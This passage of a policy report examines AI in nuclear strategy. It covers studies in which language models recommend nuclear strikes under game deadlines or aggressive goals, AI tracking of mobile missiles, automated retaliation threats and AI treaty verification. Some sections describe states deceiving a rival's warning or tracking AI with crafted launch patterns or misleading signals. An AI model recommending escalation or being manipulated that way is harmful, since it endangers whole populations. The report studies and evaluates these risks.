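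Sentences meant to increase the pressure had less effect. Prompts that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. Jensen and colleagues found no statistically significant change for the other five models.

### What the models advised on arms control

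An AI adviser that routinely argued against agreements could set back the stability scenario even if it was cautious in a crisis. A model's restraint in a crisis did not predict its support for arms control. Gemini recommended no escalation in 58 percent of responses, more than any other model, but advised against arms-control cooperation 69 percent of the time. Averaged across models, 60 percent of responses for the United States advised against cooperation, compared with 63 percent for China, 65 percent for Russia and 82 percent for North Korea.

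These figures probably overstate the models' opposition. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of the arms-control prompts, models picked it in 14 of 24 responses. All 14 proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met, which is how governments usually approach treaties. Every arms-control prompt also included a remark attributed to domestic officials. In the published example, the officials warn that a test ban might help rivals in the long run. No version left such remarks out, so their effect on the answers is unknown.

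The models were much less divided on whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons. All eight advised against it in at least 99 percent of responses.

### One model, very different answers

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) also tested GPT-5.2, the model used in both of these studies. Its prompt made a nuclear launch as attractive as possible. The model advised the only nuclear-armed side in a board game on the last turn, when retaliation was impossible and the side's leaders expected to win.

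| Test | Situation | What GPT-5.2 chose |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Leads a nuclear power against an armed rival | Tactical nuclear use in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, deadline | The same, with a fixed last turn | Tactical nuclear use in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advises a real state in a crisis | Nuclear use in under 0.01% of responses |
| Touchent | Advises the armed side against a defenseless one | Launch in 100% of runs in English |

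A single rate of nuclear use for GPT-5.2 would therefore mean very little. Much smaller changes also affect how often a model recommends launching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40 percent of runs of a version of Touchent's game that it was already certain to win. Telling it to write out its reasoning in English raised the rate to 93 percent. When the prompt stayed in English but told it to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 percent, and the reasoning more often mentioned the moral consequences of launching.

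League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a few games about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. The AI players avoided war even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes followed only when the researchers gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives may cause the escalation, while Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whose essay they discuss, blame training text full of deterrence theory and coercion. League and Dawson admit that their few runs cannot settle the matter.

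Touchent's results suggest that both the model and its goal affect whether it launches. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had the same goal and options. In English-language runs where neither side was ahead, Opus never launched and GPT-5.2 always did. But when launching was the only way to win, Opus launched in 90 percent of runs.

### Whether a game says anything about advice

Payne's 95 percent is a poor estimate of how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike, because the players were trying to win a game, whereas a government wants its country to survive. Payne's rules counted only military forces as losses in a nuclear war, and a side that attacked enemy cities could still win. League and Dawson also point out that wargames in general push players toward action.

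The games are better evidence of what could happen if officials gave an AI adviser a badly chosen task. A real staff officer might well ask for a plan to end a dispute on favorable terms before a certain date. The officer would probably not realize how much either the explicit goal or the deadline could change the answer.

Limiting models to a fixed list of options distorts the results less for escalation than for arms control. When models were allowed to reject all the listed options, they did so in 12 of 64 escalation responses. They proposed 40 alternatives across all subjects, and at least one of two reviewers matched 28 of these to the answer the model usually gave. Most of the alternatives combined listed options or attached conditions to them.

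Newer models have replaced all those tested in these studies. Jensen and colleagues collected their responses between July and October 2026 but used models from 2025 and early 2026, and neither they nor Payne tested the leading models of late 2026. Newer models may be more restrained, or they may follow aggressive instructions more skillfully. Payne found that his models resembled their predecessors in an earlier study of simpler games, which suggests that some behavior persists from one generation to the next. The exact percentages are out of date, but the sensitivity to instructions is more likely to last, since researchers found it in both 2024 and 2026.

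### Using simulated crises to test assumptions

Planners could also use AI players to examine their own ideas. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defense think tank RUSI, the researcher Leo Keay describes running detailed scenarios hundreds of times, including a US–Chinese conflict over Taiwan in 2030. He gives the model material on doctrine and past crises and requires it to weigh escalation against restraint. In his simulations, nuclear first use tends to come when a state is about to lose a regional war, well before its survival is at stake. The strikes usually remain limited and rarely bring a clear victory.

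Such a result might lead a government that had assumed its rival would use nuclear weapons only to avoid national collapse to plan a conventional victory more carefully, or to reconsider what it would gain from a limited nuclear strike of its own. Keay values the method for the range of paths it reveals and does not claim that it predicts events. Human players can run only a few games, so they may never come across a rare but dangerous path.

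Keay reports that exercises with human players led to similar conclusions. This agreement is encouraging, but the two sources are not fully independent because he also gave the model insights from wargaming. Hundreds of runs of the same model can also all contain the same mistake.

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, objects to using such games in planning without a safety case that others can audit. A language model may both play the countries and judge the results of their actions, so an error in its judgment becomes a fact in the simulated world. Matlin would use wargames to look for failures in AI advisers. The two positions are closer than they seem if planners have human experts investigate surprising simulated paths and never treat the simulation as evidence of how likely those paths are.

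AI advice can also favor restraint. Elbaum and Panter used a small model, Mistral-7B, to repeat part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues, and told it to consider ways to de-escalate before each move. Average escalation scores fell by 57 percent, and the share of simulations with nuclear actions fell from about six in ten to none. Adding a summary of research on escalation to the prompt lowered the scores by only 8 percent.

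This is promising for such a simple measure, although it comes from one model and a few dozen simulations. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their aims, so the study cannot show that the advice was good. In Payne's open-ended games, restraint put GPT-5.2 at a disadvantage because opponents learned that they could safely press it. A private adviser is less exposed to this danger, since a rival sees only what the government does. A government could also have one adviser argue for restraint and another look for weaknesses in that argument. But anyone who can add a sentence favoring restraint to an adviser's instructions can also remove or reverse it, so officials would need to control the instructions as carefully as the software.

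### What a fair test of an adviser would measure

People's decisions are the most important outcome to measure. Testers could put experienced officials through the same simulated crisis, give a randomly chosen half of them an AI adviser, and compare the two groups' decisions. Some of the advice should be deliberately wrong. Jensen and colleagues call for expert answers to their scenarios and for studies of people working with models, both of which would help fill this gap in the evidence.

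The test should use the whole system officials would have, including its standing instructions, documents and tools, because these can change its advice as much as the choice of model. Testers should repeat each question many times and vary one thing at a time: the deadline, the goal, the country, the language or the order of the options. They should also let the system answer freely, so that it can propose a conditional agreement, a delay or a call to the rival.

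Each of the adviser's tasks needs its own test. For summaries, testers could add a sign that an attack was accidental, or a sensor reading that contradicts the rest, to the source material and check whether the summary the leader reads includes it. For forecasts, they could use conventional crises that took place after the model was trained, and check whether events the adviser gives a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time. Good results would still be weak evidence about nuclear crises. For options, experts could judge whether a list leaves out a serious alternative, without knowing whether the list came from AI. As in drills for warning crews, inaction should be the wrong choice in some scenarios, in this case because restraint would invite an attack.

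Testers should count scenarios as well as responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in 29,580 responses about escalation, but those responses came from only 76 basic scenarios. If the 76 were a fair sample of possible crises, testers could be 95 percent confident only that the model would recommend nuclear use in fewer than about 4 percent of crises in a similar test. To bring that limit below 1 percent, they would need about 300 different scenarios with no such recommendation.

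## Judging how a rival will see the capability

A government can keep an AI adviser secret, but rivals can see a fleet of surveillance satellites. They can also read budgets and hear officials boast, but they have to guess how well the software works. Geist and Lohn concluded that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on what it can actually do.

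Geist and Lohn's main example is a system for finding and targeting an enemy's nuclear missile launchers. An enemy that believes in the system may enlarge its arsenal, put its missiles on alert or strike first, even if the system would fail in a war. The owner's intentions do little to reassure rivals. The United States wants to be able to track the mobile missiles of a minor nuclear power, but Russia and China fear that the same technology could later threaten their own. Geist and Lohn add that such a capability can benefit its owner without an attack, because leaders who think they could lose their weapons may back down in a crisis. Governments therefore have a reason to pursue it despite the danger.

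### Belief, performance and the system that nearly works

The danger depends on what each of two governments believes about the tracking system.

| | The launchers' owner thinks the system works | The launchers' owner thinks it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **The system's owner thinks it works** | Both expect a first strike to succeed, so each has a reason to act first | The launchers' owner feels safe but may face an attack it does not expect |
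| **The system's owner thinks it fails** | The launchers' owner goes on alert against an attack nobody plans, and the alert may look like preparation for war | Neither has a new reason to strike, even if the system would in fact work |

The system's real performance matters only once someone attacks, when it determines how many missiles survive to retaliate.

Geist and Lohn thought a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already does. As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each of 50 launchers, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. On average two or three launchers would survive, and the chance of destroying all 50 is only about 8 percent, so an attacker who mistook 95 percent for certainty would probably suffer nuclear retaliation. The launchers' owner would still be terrified of waiting, because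 it would expect to lose nearly all of them in an attack but could fire 50 missiles if it went first.

A rival would have no reason to fear a system that clearly failed. If the system clearly worked, the threatened state might replace its launchers or make concessions before a crisis began. But a working system could also let its owner attack without fear, so the claim holds better for the risk of miscalculation than for the risk of deliberate war.

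Rivals may have only a demonstration to judge by. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a report from the US foreign-policy think tank FPRI, Paul Bracken uses the term "exemplars" for small or limited successes that change what people consider feasible, such as Sputnik and AI's victory over champions at the board game Go. An exercise in which AI followed a few launchers across a test range could have a similar effect. A rival watching it might not allow for how much harder the task would be with decoys, bad weather and a whole country to search.

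### Where AI helps the search, and where it does not

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker needs a sensor to detect it, software or an analyst to recognize it, a network to relay its position, and a weapon that arrives before the launcher has moved far. AI helps most with recognition. According to Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, algorithms could combine data from many sources quickly enough to follow launchers in near-real time, and drones could monitor them for long periods. AI might also predict where launchers will go. Cold War planners already used intelligence about how the Soviet Union moved its missiles to narrow the areas they would bombard.

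Sensor coverage is a separate problem. Horowitz and colleagues found that the argument that real-time tracking is feasible assumes satellites pass over the roads every 24 minutes, with drones and other aircraft providing additional coverage. A launcher moving at 60 km/h can drive 24 km between two passes. Better image recognition doesn't help during that time unless aircraft are taking images, and they have to fly close enough to see the roads, where air defenses may be able to shoot them down.

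A disarming attack also has to succeed against the whole force at once. Horowitz points out that the attacker would need to track every launcher across a large country simultaneously, send the positions to its weapons and fire them, while the launchers kept moving and their crews tried to hide.

AI could suggest where to search for missile submarines, pick out their sounds and help follow them. The US Office of Naval Research's Task Force Ocean project collected ocean data and tried to train software to track better than people can. Navies could also place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, to detect submarines passing through.

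A sighting at a passage soon goes out of date. A submarine traveling at 10 km/h could be up to 240 km away a day later. An underwater drone following it would have to be quiet and run for a long time on limited power, and would have difficulty communicating through seawater. Horowitz judges that monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which have to use known passages, would take so many sensors that navies would need better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI.

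### How far a launcher can drive in ten minutes

A launcher moving at 60 km/h travels 1 km a minute. If an attacker's last sighting is ten minutes old when the weapon arrives, the launcher may be anywhere within 10 km of that spot, an area of about 314 square km. A weapon that destroys every launcher within 5 km would cover about 79 square km, a quarter of that area.

Covering the whole circle takes seven such weapons, one aimed at the center and six around it. Four could cover an area equal to the circle's, but round areas do not fit together without gaps or overlaps. If the sighting is only three minutes old, the circle has a radius of 3 km and one weapon is enough.

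| Age of the last sighting when the weapon arrives | Radius of the circle | Area | Weapons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 3 km | 28 square km | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 5 km | 79 square km | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 10 km | 314 square km | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 30 km | 2,827 square km | More than 36 |

The area grows with the square of the delay. AI that removed five minutes of image analysis from a 15-minute delay would shrink the area by more than half, from about 707 to 314 square km. But if the remaining ten minutes are the weapon's flight time, faster analysis cannot shorten them. The attacker would have to fire from closer, or send the weapon the launcher's new position during the flight. Sending a new position requires an unbroken view of the launcher, a working radio link and a weapon that can change course.

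The circle is a simplification. Launchers need roads or other drivable ground, which reduces the area an attacker has to cover, but tunnels and decoys make the attacker's task harder.

RAND's own model includes the limits of sensors and image processing, and the speed and destructive radius of each weapon. Geist and Lohn report that an attacker would need three W88 warheads to cover one launcher, or five of the smaller W76. The W88 figure assumes a submarine-launched missile with a ten-minute flight. Both numbers are lower than seven, and a slower launcher could explain the difference. If the launcher moved at about 34 km/h, for example, three weapons with a 5 km destructive radius would cover everywhere it could reach in ten minutes.

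At RAND's rate of three W88 warheads per launcher, destroying 50 launchers would take 150 warheads, too many for anyone to mistake the attack for a limited strike. Accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby would need only one or two warheads per launcher. Even conventional weapons could be enough if their flight time were only a few minutes. Geist and Lohn consider the conventional threat especially destabilizing because it would be much more believable than a threat to start a nuclear war.

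They infer that arms control could help, because even an attacker with a sophisticated tracking system would need to base its weapons very close to the launchers. Chances to strike might last only minutes, which would pressure the attacker to act, and if such weapons arrived near a country's borders, its leaders might conclude that they must use their missiles or lose them. Rivals could agree to keep these weapons a certain distance from the launchers, and could check compliance by looking for the weapons instead of inspecting software.

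The right distance would depend on the weapon. In three minutes, a cruise missile flying at 900 km/h covers 45 km, while a weapon flying at 6,000 km/h covers 300 km. Launchers deep inside Russia or China would be out of reach of most ground-based weapons beyond the border, so a basing limit would do more to protect a small country such as North Korea. The limit would also have to cover aircraft, which can move closer during a crisis.

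### The dispute over hidden forces

Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology is making nuclear arsenals harder to protect. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a US submarine-launched warhead's chance of destroying a hardened missile silo rose from about 9 percent in 1985 to about 90 percent by 2017. If an attacker aimed one warhead at each of 200 silos, about 182 would survive at the 1985 rate and about 20 at the 2017 rate. With two warheads per silo, about two would survive at the 2017 rate, assuming each warhead succeeds or fails independently.

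This is strong evidence that silos have become vulnerable, but the improvement came from better navigation and guidance, not from AI. Lieber and Press are more cautious about mobile forces, saying that finding them "remains a major challenge" but is becoming easier as sensors multiply and data travel faster. They also note that the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during some periods of the Cold War, so a state can evidently fail to hide its forces even from a rival without modern AI.

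Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid further cuts to its arsenal. They argue that smaller arsenals give an attacker fewer targets. They acknowledge that stronger counterforce could provoke arms races, but regard those as nearly inevitable because the same sensors and precise weapons are central to conventional war. If the United States followed this advice, its rivals would probably take it as confirmation of their fears.

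Gottemoeller (2021), in *The Standstill Conundrum*, shares the worry about mobile forces, warning that new sensors and large-scale data analysis may expose both mobile missiles and submarines and leave states unsure they could retaliate. But she thinks states could escape the worst effects by strengthening deterrence, relying more on defenses or negotiating to keep their retaliatory forces viable.

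Edward Geist, who co-wrote the RAND paper, argues the opposite in his 2023 book, *Deterrence under uncertainty*, saying that more data will not give commanders a complete picture of the battlefield. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, gives two reasons. First, faulty sensors or an enemy can supply wrong data, and software cannot always tell from the data which reports to ignore. Second, combining the reports can take too much computation to finish in time. If 20 objects could each be a launcher or a decoy, there are about a million possible combinations, and with 40 there are about a trillion.

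Lin notes that this second argument applies to the hardest cases. Most real situations may be easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough if the designers' assumptions are right. The number of combinations is therefore a weak reason to expect hidden forces to stay hidden.

Geist's argument about deception is more convincing, because it does not depend on a limit to computing power. A threatened state will respond as a rival learns to track its missiles. It knows its own launchers better than the rival does and can test decoys against a simulated attack. When radar exposed bombers, air forces flew low, jammed the signals and dropped chaff, strips of material that confuse radar. In another review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz (2025) describes the book's "fog-of-war machines," which could combine AI-made fake images and video, false signals and radar deception.

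Past forecasts also give some reason for doubt. Lin recalls that in 1996 the US Air Force's chief of staff expected that by the end of the first quarter of the 21st century, it would be possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. That quarter has now passed, and Horowitz still thinks the practical obstacles would make an attacker hesitate. He adds that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts expect.

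In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale challenges the assumption that these obstacles are independent of AI. AI that speeds up military research could make large satellite networks, missile defenses and more precise guidance cheap enough to build at scale. This is a serious objection because Horowitz's obstacles are mostly engineering and cost problems. But a government would still have to manufacture and launch the satellites, so rivals would see the network growing and have time to prepare. They might also become alarmed long before it worked.

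Other recent work also focuses on how states might react to a capability that is still emerging. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence, argues that nuclear powers moving toward hair-trigger alert would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. Perry World House describes a more far-reaching idea from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, that the prospect of a rival developing superintelligent AI could open a window for a disarming preventive strike, which would be a response to a forecast.

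None of these works shows that any country can now track all of a major power's mobile missiles or submarines. For now, Geist and Horowitz have the better case about how well the technology performs. Their case may not reassure a government that fears for its deterrent, since Geist also holds that AI could greatly affect strategic stability even if retaliatory forces remain safe.

### Confidence in fooling the other side

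The Subversionists at RAND's workshops pointed out that a state that expects to fool a rival's AI may become calmer if it wants to hide its launchers, or bolder if it wants to hide a first strike. Geist and Lohn imagine an attacker who has found a pattern of launches and trajectories that the rival's warning AI would classify as safe while missiles were on their way.

Even the calming kind of deception has the drawback that it works best in secret. A state that told its rival about its decoys would weaken the rival's confidence in a first strike, but it would also help the rival improve its software. If the state says nothing, it feels safe while the rival still believes its own tracking system works. This is the case in the table above where an attack surprises both sides, since the attacker does not expect retaliation.

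Participants in one of RAND's workshops suggested defeating a tracking system by attacking its sensors and communications instead of its AI. This might work better than decoys, but it would be far more provocative. A government whose satellites suddenly went blind in a crisis could reasonably suspect that a nuclear attack was about to follow.

An attacker would have trouble confirming that it could fool a warning system, because testing its methods on the real one would risk discovery. Wargames suggest that people may act on such an advantage anyway. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites games by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer in which some groups of officers, officials and academics could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system. Many did so, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with such an exploit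 launched a nuclear attack. The games did not test whether people would try to deceive an AI system, but the temptation is similar. Keeping satellite and radar readings independent would reduce that temptation.

### Automated retaliation as a threat

A government may also want a rival to believe that a machine could launch its weapons. Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver knows that only he can still swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether automating a nuclear launch has the same effect. Their scenario left the launch to a computer, unlike Perimetr, which delegated it to an officer.

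Members of the public took part in two experiments in the United Kingdom, and members of Parliament (MPs) took part in a third. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. In two others, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one of these, Putin would make the decision to launch, and in the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected the attack.

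In the first experiment, explicit threats had a clear effect whoever controlled the weapons. The share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning rose from 35 to 56 percent. Support for ignoring the warning fell from 54 to 45 percent.

The next table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that Putin would carry out himself.

| Did automation make people... | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
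|---|---|---|---|
| **think nuclear use more likely if NATO ignored the threat?** | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No clear difference (0.6 points) |
| **less willing to ignore the threat?** | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| **think accidental nuclear use more likely?** | Yes, by more than 13 points | Yes | No clear difference (1.6 points) |

The second experiment was a harder test because Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences stressing whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The MPs, who also read this version, put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent for both explicit threats, yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was in control, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

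The evidence that automation makes threats more effective is therefore real but inconsistent. Nine percentage points of 117 MPs is about ten people, and none of them faced a real crisis. In the scenario, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the automated system was on. A real government would find it hard to prove this to a rival, whose doubt could weaken the threat.

In the first experiment, Russia's explicit threats made the public see it as more threatening and made them more willing to raise military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automation did not significantly worsen this backlash, so a leader who had already decided to make an explicit threat might see little political reason to keep a person in control. The more serious drawback of automation is the risk of a false alarm. In the scenario, a mistaken detection of a NATO missile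 would launch a nuclear weapon even if NATO had obeyed every demand.

### Russian and Western ideas of deterrence

Governments may also misread each other because they mean different things by deterrence. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) explains that the Russian word *sderzhivanie* is closer to "restraining" or "holding back." Western deterrence relies mainly on the threat of a response, while the Russian idea includes acting early to limit what an opponent can do. It combines nuclear, conventional and non-military measures in peace and war. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy calls for keeping an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation, whereas Western governments tend to prefer clearer signals.

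Russia might move mobile missiles out of their bases early in a crisis to discourage NATO from intervening. Western software that has learned to treat such movements as preparation for an attack might then report a high risk of war. If NATO raised its own alert level in response, Russian software could classify that as confirmation of hostile plans. The two sides would have escalated inadvertently, even though every system worked as its designers intended.

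Schwartz and Horowitz describe a similar case from before modern AI, a Soviet computer program called VRYAN that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it selective data that tended to support what they already believed about US aggression. Its biased results contributed to a war scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to Able Archer, a NATO exercise.

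Zatsepina sees a further danger in reflexive control, a Russian approach that tries to steer an opponent's decisions by shaping the information they receive. A state skilled at this might try to feed misleading signals to a rival's AI. The attempt could easily go wrong if the software's output, or the way officials interpreted it, differed from what its planners had foreseen.

Zatsepina's study analyzes doctrine and official statements and makes no claim about how Russia's nuclear systems use AI. It identifies a plausible danger but does not measure it. AI could also narrow the gap between the two ideas of deterrence. Western analysts already tend to assume that Russian strategists think as they do, and Zatsepina cites researchers who believe AI could help each side explore the other's motives and red lines. A model trained on Russian doctrine might correct some Western assumptions, provided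 its developers did not build their own assumptions into it.

An assessor could test this by giving the same record of military movements to the software and to specialists in the rival's doctrine, then comparing their independent conclusions about what the rival intended. The differences would show officials which of the software's judgments to distrust in a crisis.

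## Using AI to reduce distrust

Intelligence about a rival's forces can help a state attack them, but it can also show that the rival is not preparing an attack. Geist and Lohn rest their optimistic case on the second use. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. **Secret preparation gets harder.** AI improves the collection and analysis of intelligence, so a state has less chance of readying an attack unnoticed.
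2. **Allies need less reassurance.** A government under American protection that can see what its neighbors are doing worries less about a surprise.
3. **Forces can shrink.** The United States needs fewer weapons if its allies take less convincing that it would fight for them.
4. **Rivals have less to fear.** A smaller American arsenal looks less like preparation for a first strike. The rival can relax too, which makes the allies safer still.

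Geist and Lohn think this could become a virtuous circle that greatly reduces the risk of war. But they attach three conditions.

| Condition | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| All sides have equivalent intelligence and analysis | The weaker state feels exposed, grows more suspicious and may hide its forces or put them on alert |
| The rivals' intentions are really benign | Better intelligence reveals real preparations, and allies ask for more protection |
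| Officials' confidence in the whole system is justified | Leaders relax while an attack is coming, or take an exercise for an attack |

Equal access is the hardest condition to meet, because images showing that a missile brigade is at rest also reveal where to target it. A state can avoid part of this problem by sharing or seeking information about readiness and numbers but not exact positions. For example, it could learn that a rival's bombers carry no weapons without being able to track each mobile launcher.

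The third step is also doubtful because the United States does not size its arsenal only to satisfy allies. Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) cites a Pentagon estimate that China may have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. It also cites a congressional commission that wanted Washington to decide what forces it needs to face two large nuclear rivals before designing new limits. If the size of the U.S. arsenal depends mainly on those rivals, reassuring allies would reduce it very little. Better intelligence about China's expansion might even lead the United States to enlarge it.

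Geist and Lohn also warn that if a state believes it can predict how a rival will escalate, it may take risks that uncertainty would have discouraged.

### How software can check a treaty

Verification, or checking whether a state keeps to an agreement, is the most developed use of AI for reducing distrust, and the Federation of American Scientists lists some forms of it among the lower-risk uses. One group at RAND's Arlington workshop suggested that an AI system could be the arms control regime, monitoring compliance and ruling on violations without human input. That seems a long way off, since governments argue about what a treaty requires as well as about the facts. Software can do three narrower jobs.

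**Finding changes in satellite images.** A program first lines up two images so that each point on the ground falls in the same place in both. It then corrects for differences in sun angle, season and cloud. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, compares the images patch by patch and marks those that differ in ways its trainers labeled as important, such as a new road or a ventilation shaft. An analyst then looks at the marked patches. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) reports that newer satellites can also detect heat from reactors and enrichment plants. Early attempts to combine heat data with AI are promising, but fully automatic detection remains difficult because states disguise these sites.

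**Combining different sensors.** The organization that monitors nuclear tests worldwide records ground vibrations, sound waves in the ocean, very low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles. It uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes. Suppose that about one in a thousand suspicious events is an explosion, and that an explosion is 50 times likelier than an earthquake to produce the ground vibrations recorded from a new event. The odds that the event was an explosion are then only about 1 to 20. If radioactive particles are also detected, and an explosion is 100 times likelier than an earthquake to produce them, the odds rise to 5 to 1, or about 83 percent. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the two measurements err independently, and the same condition applies to satellites and radars in early warning.

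**Flagging anomalies at declared sites.** The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian nuclear material. Its inspectors use seals, cameras and operating records. Software can learn the normal pattern of activity in camera footage and flag departures from it, such as a crane moving a fuel container at night. The agency is also working with "digital twins," simulated copies of a facility. Inspectors can investigate when instrument readings differ from those the simulation predicts.

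Few published studies measure how well these uses of AI work. One of the better ones tested NET-VISA, a statistical program that computer scientists built for the nuclear-test monitoring network. In results published in 2013, it missed about 60 percent fewer events than the network's existing automatic software and found some that human analysts had missed. Most of those events were natural, so the result is better evidence that the program can detect tremors than that it can catch a state trying to hide a test. The IAEA aims for a roughly 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion, but that is a target for the inspection system and does not measure any AI.

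Rare events cause the same difficulty in verification as in missile warning. A program might search a million image patches, ten of which contain secret construction. If it catches 90 percent of the real cases and wrongly flags one ordinary patch in a thousand, analysts would receive nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 percent of the alerts would be real. That would be alarming in early warning, but it is a good result in verification, where analysts have weeks to check about 1,000 patches instead of a million.

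Other limits are harder to work around. A satellite cannot see how many warheads are inside a missile. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, relied on inspectors to count them, and its negotiators simplified what they could not easily count. The treaty counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Both countries also keep warheads in reserve that they could load onto existing missiles. The Congressional Research Service expects that a treaty covering every type of warhead would need intrusive inspections, and image analysis would not remove that need. States also refuse to share much of the data that would improve the software, such as images of their own weapons and records of how they have hidden things.

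### Whether concealment will outrun detection

The first step of the chain assumes that AI will help detection more than concealment. Allison and Herzog question this for a would-be nuclear state's covert weapons program. AI could give such a state expertise in design and enrichment that once required skilled people. Companies improve general-purpose AI every few months because it sells, while agencies tend to upgrade their detection tools in jumps after a crisis, as they did after the discovery of Iraq's secret program in 1991.

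Their model gives concealment and detection a score each. Concealment starts at 20 and follows an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling of 120. Detection starts at 50 and rises in steps. The chance that a secret program escapes notice depends on the gap between them, concealment minus detection:

chance of escaping = 0.9 / (1 + e^(−0.4 × gap))

When detection leads by 10 points, a program has less than a 2 percent chance of escaping. The chance is 45 percent when the scores are equal and 88 percent when concealment leads by 10 points. Because the chance changes so sharply over this range, the results depend mainly on when one score overtakes the other.

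Allison and Herzog assume that a state attempts a secret program about once in 20 years on average. They compare ordinary upgrades to detection with a "moonshot," a crash effort to make three larger upgrades earlier. The last two columns assume that more states attempt secret programs once concealment is clearly ahead of detection. The figures show the chance of at least one undetected program within ten years.

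| How fast concealment doubles at first | Ordinary upgrades | Crash program | Ordinary upgrades, states exploit the lead | Crash program, states exploit the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Every 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Every 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Early investment in detection nearly removes the risk if growth is slow. At the fastest growth rate, this investment makes little difference unless states respond to the lead, because concealment overtakes even the improved detectors after about 17 months. Allison and Herzog conclude that in that case governments would do better to restrict dangerous AI capabilities and reduce states' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

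The paper acknowledges that its numbers are assumptions, so its percentages are not forecasts. Some of its results are also less secure than they look. In the most favorable case, detection leads concealment by only about two points at the end of the decade, and by the model's equations, concealment would overtake it about four months later. The paper also states that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fastest cases, but its formula gives a reduction of about 6 percent.

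The model does support the more modest point that the date of an upgrade can matter more than its size. This is a reason not to assume, in the stability scenario, that AI makes the world more transparent. The model has little direct bearing on the United States and Russia, which already know a great deal about each other's weapons and need to know what has changed.

### What the United States and Russia still exchange

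New START expired on February 5, 2026. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. *After New START* (2026) argues that the treaty's verification measures mattered as much as these limits, because inspections confirmed what each side declared and notifications made routine movements easier to understand.

Those checks had been failing for years. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing British and French nuclear weapons and Western aims in Ukraine. Russia ended its data exchanges and consultations but promised to keep to the main limits.

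Putin offered in September 2025 to keep observing New START's limits after the treaty ended. The offer covered one year and included no verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The paper adds that budget cuts have left American agencies less able to carry out a new agreement. Washington did not answer Putin's offer before the deadline. No legally binding limit remains on deploying the weapons the treaty covered, Liang (2026) notes in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Russian officials said on February 11, 2026, that they would respect the caps as long as the United States did. Six days later, Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said he knew of no informal agreement to do so, RFE/RL reported.

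One exchange between the United States and Russia seems to have survived. Under a 1988 agreement, each country notifies the other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. In August 2026, the United States and 40 other countries called on states to give such notice. *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026), from the state broadcaster RT, reports that Russia's Foreign Ministry dismissed the appeal but said Russia already notifies the United States on a reciprocal basis. This is Russia's own account of its conduct, though it would gain little by inventing it.

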